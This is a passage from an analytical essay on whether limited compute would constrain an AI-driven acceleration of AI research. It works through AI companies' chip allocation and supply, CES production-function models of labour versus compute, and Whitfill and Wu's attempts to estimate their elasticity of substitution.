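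University researchers usually can't raise $335 million. A university group with eight H100s running continuously has 5,760 GPU-hours a month, enough for about 69 runs of the 1-billion-parameter model. One run of the 10-billion-parameter model would take six weeks on those GPUs. One run of the 100-billion-parameter model would take almost 12 years, and renting that much GPU time would cost $2.5 million. Such a group can do research that needs only one or a few GPUs, like the NanoGPT speedrun, but it can't check for itself whether a method still works in a large model. AI agents wouldn't help much, because a single agent that proposed ten runs of the 1-billion-parameter model a day would submit about four times as many as eight GPUs can complete.

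### Taking chips from customers

Researchers at AI companies are short of compute partly because of how the companies choose to divide it. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it could give researchers more by serving fewer customers. The company writes in its filing that it has consistently had more customer demand than compute, even though serving paying customers took no more than 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026.

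Moving chips from serving customers to research would be expensive. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in that half-year with $2.4 billion of serving compute, or almost $7 for every dollar. Moving $500 million of that compute to research would have given researchers about 8% more compute and lost the company $3.4 billion in revenue. This estimate uses the average revenue per dollar of serving compute. The loss could be smaller if Anthropic dropped its least profitable users first, or larger if customers left for good. The lost revenue could have bought several times as much compute as the company moved, though not immediately.

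A company can also move its serving compute to research only once. If Anthropic had served no users, paying or free, its research compute would have risen by about half. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, a pace at which it grows by half every three and a half months. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving in 2025, so closing its service would have doubled its research compute. That might be worth the lost revenue to a company that expects research to speed up sharply within months. A company that expects the race to last for years has more reason to keep its customers, because current and expected revenue from them helps it finance the next cluster.

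Some chips also suit one use better than another. In 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's rival xAI. Anthropic planned to use the site mainly to relax usage limits for Claude customers. Colossus 1 has several kinds of GPU, which reportedly made it inefficient for training xAI's model (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*). A company couldn't simply switch such a site from serving customers to large training runs, although it could still use it for agents or small experiments.

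Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by moving compute from research to customers. Companies would log every job on their chips, publish the share of compute that goes to improving AI capabilities, and have an outside auditor check it. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, leaving its researchers and agents less than a third as much for that work, while customers get 51%. The company would still earn money from its chips, so the proposal would cost it less than switching them off.

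### How quickly companies have added chips

OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Data-centre operators measure capacity by electrical power, but newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so OpenAI's compute grew faster than its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

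Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the leading companies' compute, so their share of the total has been rising. Total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to other users, so the leading companies can still increase their share. But if a company with a tenth of the world's AI compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would need all of it within about five years. Several such companies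 together would reach the limit sooner. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

Chip production can still jump in a short time. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined compute equalled that of about 2 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their combined compute doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

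### Waiting for chips, memory and power

A company with more good experiments than GPUs to run them can't order a new cluster and use it the same month. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it bought much of its 2026 capacity based on forecasts from 2025. Large data centres can take years to build, as can chip and memory factories. Tom's Hardware also reports that land, transformers, cooling equipment and high-end GPUs are in short supply, and that electricity companies are struggling to supply new sites.

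A company that needs compute quickly can rent existing chips at a higher price. Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which cost much more than multiyear contracts. It named these deals as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Renting gives one company more compute but leaves less for others. If agents made every laboratory want more experiments at the same time, prices would rise well before the number of chips did.

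High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI chip's processor and supplies it with data quickly, accounts for 63% of the cost of the chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Memory also limits how many agents can run at once, because each needs room for the model's working notes on its task. Epoch AI estimates that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models. Even 1% of the lower figure would be 330,000 agents, about 60 times Anthropic's total staff of roughly 5,300. So cognitive labour could still increase hugely despite a shortage of chips for agents. It would be harder to find enough compute for all the experiments those agents might propose.

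Electricity and construction become harder to scale as clusters grow. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. If OpenAI's capacity tripled again in 2026, it would reach 5.7 gigawatts, and the added capacity would cost about $144 billion to build at that price. Another tripling in 2027 would cost over $430 billion. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so other companies would pay much of this at first and expect to earn it back. For comparison, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud and internet companies expect to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 for all their customers and their own products. Part of that pays for leases and power contracts for later years.

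In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. These companies can borrow to spend more, and AI companies can raise money from investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

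In the longer term, compute growth depends on revenue. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. To recoup the money, it would need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled in the spring of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, then grew more slowly to $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

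If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of this capacity, because it can end few of the contracts early. It could then give its researchers many of the chips meant for customers. Experiments might be easier to run for a while, even though the company could no longer afford its next round of chips.

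## How fast could research go if AI labour grew and compute did not?

Suppose agents gave an AI company a thousand times as much cognitive labour while its stock of chips for experiments stayed the same. Amdahl's law treats the wait for those experiments as fixed, so its limit on the speed-up is the same however clever the agents are. In practice, people with plenty of time and few GPUs plan their runs more carefully, which makes up for some of the missing compute. Economists model this partial replacement with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, and most of the argument about AI research is over the value of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

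### The production formula

Economists call it the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*K* stands for experiment compute, *L* for cognitive labour and *Y* for the pace of research. Each is a multiple of its level today, so all three start at 1. α is the weight of compute. At the starting point, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%. ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

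To see what happens on a fixed cluster, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow. When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of *L*, so it shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and the pace approaches a ceiling of

α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), so no number of agents could make research go more than about 5.7 times as fast as today. The ceiling rises quickly as ρ approaches zero. At zero it disappears, and the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. With α = 0.5, the pace then grows with the square root of labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which earlier modelled research that relies more and more on compute, used σ = 1 as its working assumption, which is the same as ρ = 0.

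These are the results for α = 0.5 and a fixed amount of compute:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | None |

The last four rows are all between 2.4x and 3.2x with ten times the labour, but they are far apart with a thousand times the labour. A company therefore can't learn much from its early experience with agents about which row applies to it.

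### How much compute matters to begin with

The ceilings also depend on α, which gets much less attention. Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) assumes α = 0.5 throughout, so compute and labour start out equally important.

Some evidence suggests that compute deserves more weight. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times more compute. The formula treats the two inputs alike when α = 0.5, so ten times the compute would give the same 2.4x to 3.2x as ten times the labour. Getting 5x at ρ = 0 requires α = 0.7, and a thousand times the labour then makes research 8 times as fast instead of 32. With this higher α, the ceiling also falls from 32x to 6x at ρ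 = −0.2, and from 5.7x to 2.4x at ρ = −0.4.

This is one person's guess, and the Gemini programme uses compute for large training runs as well as experiments. But company budgets support the same conclusion. If a company divides its money so that an extra dollar does as much good spent on chips as on staff, compute's share of the spending equals α. OpenAI's research compute cost more than six times as much as its salaries in 2024, which would imply an α of about 0.86 and, at ρ = −0.2, a ceiling of only 2.1x. Counting pay in shares, if the salary figure omits it, would lower α, as would excluding compute used for things other than experiments. With α = 0.3, the same ceiling would be 411x. The numbers below use α = 0.5 because Davidson does, but they may well be too high.

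### Epoch AI's case for an early fizzle

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI is unlikely to improve AI software ever faster on fixed hardware (a "software intelligence explosion"), because software progress needs both thinking and experimental data, and the two are probably complements.

Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI concedes that this only suggests that experiments matter and can't show whether labour could replace them. It also points out that researchers have been automating parts of their work for decades, with programming libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently language models, and that the gains have been marginal. That was a fair summary in early 2025, before agents wrote most of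 the code at companies like Anthropic. The automation argument also concerns how research tasks depend on each other more than how labour depends on compute.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of σ on other industries. Economists have estimated that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, which Epoch AI writes would be enough to make an explosion "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. A σ of exactly 0.7 means ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of 5.0x. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives 5.7x.

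Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI got from there to less than a tenfold improvement. A ceiling on the pace doesn't limit the total, since a company that researched five times as fast for long enough could still improve its software a millionfold. But ideas also get harder to find. In a model set out by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, software quality *A* grows at a rate proportional to

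*E*^λ / *A*^β

where *E* is research labour, λ is how strongly progress responds to more of it, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI research, they put β at 1.01, so each doubling of software quality roughly halves the growth rate if research effort stays constant.

Combining the two gives a result close to Epoch AI's. If unlimited labour raised the pace to its ceiling of 5.7x, growth would return to its original rate once software was about 5.7 times better, and would keep slowing after that. With ρ = −0.2, this would happen once software was about 32 times better. The calculation is rough because it takes β from one model and the ceiling from another. It also assumes that better software doesn't make experiments cheaper, which Davidson disputes.

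Epoch AI says that the evidence for its conclusion is of low quality, that it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, and that it can't rule out a σ of 1 or more. It would consider an explosion about as likely as not if labour were the only input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu later tried to estimate σ from AI companies' data, but their two models gave opposite results.

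### Are the estimates from other industries too low?

Davidson says he has been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2x and 100x. He thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Two of his reasons, that experiments can be made to use less compute and that some kinds of progress need little of it, concern changes to the research itself. The rest concern the estimates.

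One objection to these estimates of ρ is that they have to be extrapolated far beyond their data. According to Davidson, the data usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Doubling labour raises output 1.38-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 1.41-fold if it is 0, a difference of about 2%. With a thousand times the labour, output rises 4.9-fold and 32-fold for the same two values. Economists don't have to rely on that 2% difference to estimate ρ, because they can also look at how firms change their spending when wages change, but no factory has ever had a thousand times as many workers for the same machines. The objection is a good one, but it applies just as much to Davidson's own range, since a ρ of −0.1 is no safer a guide than −0.4 if the formula can't be trusted that far from the data.

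Davidson also argues that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, and that ρ = 0 fits long-run economic growth well. He borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that a firm at first can't do much with extra workers without more equipment, but over time people invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Human organisations might take decades to do this, while fast-thinking agents could reorganise AI research in days or weeks.

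The comparison may not carry over. Over the long run, economies accumulate capital as well as workers, so their history doesn't show what happens when labour grows and capital can't. New research methods also need testing, and if the tests are training runs, agents can't finish them in days just by thinking quickly.

As an extreme example, Davidson says that with unlimited agents, labour could replace compute completely, because some agents could do the arithmetic of a training run in their heads. He adds that this wouldn't be feasible in practice. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce one token, so an agent that did one multiplication per token would need at least 100 billion times as much compute as a GPU doing the multiplication directly. Because agents also run on chips, this would make a shortage of compute far worse.

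The data also cover firms that hired more workers, whereas agents could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times, which is above the 5.7x ceiling for ρ = −0.4. If they are right, the manufacturing estimate is too low for AI research or α is below 0.5. However, the survey had only eight respondents, and none of them has seen a company like that.

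In Prime Intellect's comparison, Claude Fable 5 improved the speedrun recipe much more than GPT-5.5 did with the same GPU-hours. This is some firmer evidence that a smarter agent can get more out of a fixed amount of compute, at least on a small model. Thinking faster helps less, because it doesn't shorten the training runs.

Smarter agents don't automatically exceed the formula's ceiling, though, because the calculation already lets *L* grow without limit. They exceed it only if they learn more from each GPU-hour, which has the same effect as more compute. So this reply mostly supports Davidson's separate argument that experiments can be made to use less compute.

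For his range, he relies most on the reply that the implied ceilings are implausibly low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up AI progress tenfold, which rules out ρ below −0.3. He also doubts that the ceiling is under 30x, and a ceiling of at least 30x would rule out most values below −0.2. He reached these views by talking to AI researchers and listing what they could do with abundant labour. They could design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early and optimise every part of the code, whereas a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from this kind of effort.

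The list makes a ceiling of 2x hard to believe, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is 8x or 80x, because nobody has measured how far these savings go. The estimate of ρ also comes from a guess about the ceiling, so it isn't independent evidence of how high the ceiling is. The estimate depends on α too. With α = 0.7, a ceiling of at least 10x requires ρ above −0.15, so someone with the same intuition would have to believe that labour and compute replace each other more easily. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could argue that the maximum speed is low, and thinks this is worth exploring.

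### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole increase would have to come from better software.

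To meet this definition, software would have to improve 100,000-fold within a year. If it normally improves three- to fourfold a year, that requires an average pace 8 to 10 times as fast as normal. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate, that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which lowers the required speed-up to about six times. Both figures are above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4.

This also assumes that improvements stay as easy to find as they are today. If β is about 1, a 32x pace kept up for a whole year would make software only around 40 to 60 times better. An explosion of the size Davidson describes therefore couldn't happen with ρ = −0.2 and a fixed number of experiments. His 10–40% has to come mainly from cases where ρ is closer to zero or where better software lets experiments use less compute. This fits his view that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early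 stages but could well do so after a few tenfold improvements. He bases the claim about the early stages on ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 giving similar results up to about a thousand times the labour, but in the table the results for the two values already differ threefold at that point.

Having no ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. With ρ = 0 and α = 0.5, doubling the labour raises the pace by only 41%, which doesn't make up for ideas becoming twice as hard to find. Davidson nevertheless thinks that with ρ = 0 the returns to software research are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Chan and colleagues' average estimate of λ is far more favourable to labour. It is 1.40, which means that doubling labour raises the pace 2.6-fold. With full automation, progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if limits on compute and data are ignored.

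These two views of labour can't both be right. Chan and colleagues themselves offer one explanation. The estimates of λ and β come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to labour may have come from compute. They warn that the returns would be lower if compute were fixed. They also list reasons why the returns could be higher, such as improvements made after the main training run, which most estimates leave out.

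Cunningham and colleagues use a different test, based on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. They calculate that an acceleration would sustain itself without more people or compute if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the gain per point has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that it has been rising. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In a note about the same work, METR (2026) says that shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could make an acceleration fade, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

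*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which hardware can grow too. When software research is fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. But higher output pays for more research in this model, so the result isn't about fixed compute.

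### Agents use chips that experiments need

The calculations so far assume that the extra labour uses no compute, but agents run on chips that could be running experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, 44% of its total at the time. It estimated that these chips could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that AI could already do.

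The range around that figure runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, mainly because it is hard to say how many tokens make up a day's work. An estimate based on the speed of human thought gives about 240,000 tokens, while one based on GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks gives 800,000 to 8 million. In a similar calculation, Chan and colleagues get 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

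Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 10,000 staff in total. If OpenAI had used all its chips to run agents, the agents could have done the work of about 16 million people, 1,600 times that number. But OpenAI would then have had no chips left for experiments.

The production formula can show how a company should divide its chips. Suppose it would have *n* times today's labour if it used all its research chips for agents, and it gives them a share *s* of the chips. Then *L* = *ns* and *K* = 1 − *s*. With α = 0.5, research goes fastest when

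*s*/(1 − *s*) = *n*^(σ − 1)

For *n* = 1,000, ignoring the company's human researchers, this gives:

| ρ | Pace if the labour were free | Best share of chips for agents | Pace with chips divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9x | 12% | 3.6x |
| −0.2 | 10x | 24% | 6.2x |
| 0 | 32x | 50% | 16x |

Running the agents takes away between a quarter and half of the gain. If labour and compute are complements (σ < 1), a company whose agents become more efficient should give them a smaller share of its chips and use the rest for experiments. With a million times the labour at ρ = −0.2, the best share for agents falls from 24% to 9%. Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute is within this range, but we can't infer the company's ρ from it, because its agents can't yet do a researcher's whole job and it may not divide its chips in the best way.

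Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies the agents' side of this division in more detail. His model holds inference compute fixed and separates two kinds of improvement. *Efficiency* is how much research work agents do with each unit of compute, and *capability* is the share of research tasks they can do. Neither improvement is enough alone, because agents that only become more efficient eventually have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks, and agents that only become more capable have to spread the same compute over more tasks.

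Unlike the formula above, the model applies σ to research tasks and sets it at 0.61. If AI could do half the tasks, unlimited efficiency at them would raise research output at most sixfold. If AI could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. Separating which tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them also deals with a problem in simpler models, where enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's example, those models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

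An explosion requires both capability and efficiency to grow faster than the research effort needed to improve them. Tadepalli expresses this as a return, which must be above 1 for each. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

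Tadepalli deliberately leaves out experiment compute, so the 49% doesn't include any limit on experiments. Adding such a limit, with everything else the same, could only lower the 49%. The chips needed to run agents could therefore be enough to prevent an explosion even if experiments were unlimited.

### A million researchers at once

A company that doubles its researchers rarely doubles its results, because some of the new people repeat others' work or have to wait for it. Economists call this stepping on toes, and represent it by raising labour to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, chosen only as an illustration, a thousand times as many agents do only about 32 times as much useful work. At ρ = −0.2, research then becomes 4.2 times as fast instead of 10 times. If the company also has to divide its chips between agents and experiments, research becomes only about 2.7 times as fast. The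 ceiling on the speedup is still 32x, but the company needs far more agents to get near it.

This still assumes that adding enough agents can always speed research up a little more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at any given moment. His example is a team trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over.

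Better tools can raise this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, either research effort or parallelization technology limits the pace of research, whichever is scarcer. He thinks research effort has usually been scarcer, which would explain why standard growth models could ignore parallelization technology.

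With automated researchers, growth could depend on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as quickly as the supply of research effort grows, explosive growth occurs as standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

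In AI research, one obstacle is the latency of experiments, which would remain even if a company had all the compute it wanted.

The other obstacle is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they work on different things, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. In some ways this should be easier for agents than for people, because a new agent can start with everything another one knows, without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this.

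But agents also resemble each other more than people do. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The speedrun results fit this concern, since almost all the models Prime Intellect tested came up with similar ideas, even though different companies had trained them. The ideas of copies of a single model would presumably overlap even more. He thinks that developers could eventually make agents more varied than a human team, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

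He also lists ways automation could speed up research that don't depend on the number of agents. Each agent can get better at choosing experiments, and unlike several of Google's researchers, agents don't leave to start competing companies. He concludes that limits on parallel work won't necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion, but that forecasts need to include these limits and hardly anyone has tried to measure them.

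He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, for instance making the NanoGPT speedrun faster. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a project goes on. The results would show how many agents it takes before new ones mostly repeat others' work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that number.

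## Have researchers and compute replaced each other in past AI research?

Epoch AI borrowed its value of σ from US factories because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when people still did nearly all the thinking, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as wages and compute prices changed.

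### How prices can reveal σ

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have responded by buying far more compute for each researcher. If extra compute is of little use without people to plan experiments, the company should have bought only slightly more. For a company that does its research as cheaply as possible, the production formula implies

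ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of a unit of compute. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per person rises by σ%. If σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of the research budget as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, its share shrinks.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by fitting this equation to their data. They gave each company its own constant, so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

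### What they measured and what they guessed

No company publishes all of these numbers. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a database of private companies, which doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. For wages, Whitfill and Wu used DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled the gaps with job adverts, news reports and websites where employees report their pay. Compute prices came from Epoch AI's data on GPU rents, combined with guesses about which chips each company used each year.

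Experiment compute was the hardest to measure. They added up the training compute of each company's notable models, and repeated the previous year's total if a company had released nothing major. Then they divided each total by three, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year.

The ratio may be far from a third, since Epoch AI estimates that most of what OpenAI counted as training spending in 2024 didn't go to the final runs of released models. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate of σ if the ratio stays the same over time, because it only shifts the constant in the equation. But the estimate is wrong if the share of compute that companies used for experiments rose or fell while compute was getting cheaper.

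### Two versions, two answers

In the first version, Whitfill and Wu count experiment compute in FLOP and get a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. On a fixed cluster with α = 0.5, a thousand times as much labour would make research about 330 times as fast, compared with 32 times if σ were 1.

In the second version, they count near-frontier experiments by dividing a company's experiment compute by its training compute. A company whose training runs become ten times larger therefore needs ten times as much experiment compute to run the same number of experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, the inputs would be perfect complements, meaning that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

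The standard errors, which measure how far an estimate might be off by chance, are 0.34 for the first version and 0.18 for the second. They grow to 0.66 and 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for mistakes in the data they guessed. With these larger errors, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first version and extends up to 0.7 for the second. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 is at the top of the second range and well below the first.

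The same data can give both answers, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Its experiment compute is always a third of its training compute, as in Whitfill and Wu's data.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times as many |
| Annual cost of a researcher | $300,000 | $300,000 | None |
| Price of 10¹⁸ FLOP | $20 | $2 | A tenth |
| Experiment compute | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
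| Largest training run | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 times as large |
| Cost of an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP | $2,000 | $200 | A tenth |
| Cost of an experiment 1% as large as that run | $60,000 | $6 million | 100 times as much |

Spending on experiments rises from $2 million to $200 million, and spending on researchers from $30 million to $300 million. If an experiment always takes 10²⁰ FLOP, its price has fallen to a tenth of what it was, and the company runs 100 times as many experiments per researcher. Since 100 = 10², σ is 2. The company has moved its budget towards the input that got cheaper, as it would if experiments and researchers were good substitutes.

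If a useful experiment has to be 1% as large as the largest training run, its price has risen a hundredfold. The company can run 33 of these experiments in both years, so the number per researcher falls to a tenth. Since 10 = 100^0.5, σ is now 0.5. Experiments take up a larger share of the company's budget because they have become more expensive and the company can't do without them.

The assumption about the ratio matters more in the second version. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, and only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero then means that headcount had almost no relation to the relative price of compute, after adjusting for the growth of training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. The second version also explains more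 of the variation in the data, 98% compared with 86% for the first, but this is partly automatic because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

The choice between the versions largely determines whether software could improve ever faster on fixed hardware. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, such an explosion requires the response to extra research effort (λ) to exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β), as it does in Chan and colleagues' estimates. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

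### How stable are the estimates?

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Calculation | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
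| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. All but the last row allow for guessed data.

The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar, but the first version is less stable than that suggests. With different compute prices, σ falls below 1, making the inputs weak complements. At σ = 0.89, the speed-up would be capped at about 325x, so compute would hardly constrain the early part of an acceleration. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The second version's estimate is close to zero or negative in every row, though all of these rows rely on the same assumption about the ratio.

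The last row addresses the possibility that some other factor raises both wages and compute use. If researchers became more productive, for instance, companies might both pay them more and give them more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the changes in wages relative to compute prices that local pay for skilled workers can predict, since local pay is unlikely to affect how AI research works. Local pay predicts relative prices very well in the first version but only marginally well in the second, which accounts for the growth of training runs. Training runs grew as compute got cheaper, so accounting for their growth leaves little of the price change.

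### Objections and replies

The analysis uses 27 observations, one per company per year (though the periods the paper lists add up to only 25). Standard errors of this kind are unreliable with only four companies, and a few wrong guesses could change the result. Readers of an early version raised more specific problems, and Whitfill and Wu accepted several.

One reader pointed out that Whitfill and Wu's method gives OpenAI only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of experiment compute for 2023 and 2024 together. That would cost about $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that even a large error would not change their estimate of σ if it is unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that the discrepancy should make people less certain of the estimates. That condition may not hold, because relative prices moved mostly in one direction over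 the decade and would therefore be correlated with any gradual change in how much compute companies used without publishing a model.

Another reader doubted that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its GPUs would raise it 1.18-fold. A company minimising its costs would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the reader thought Anthropic spent only about 0.28 times as much. Whitfill and Wu replied that the best available figures, for OpenAI's salaries and research compute in 2024, give a ratio of 0.7, which is closer to 2.5 but still well below it. They agreed that the true costs may be more complicated than wages and rents, because hiring very quickly is disruptive, large buyers of chips may get discounts, and companies may buy compute for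 future use.

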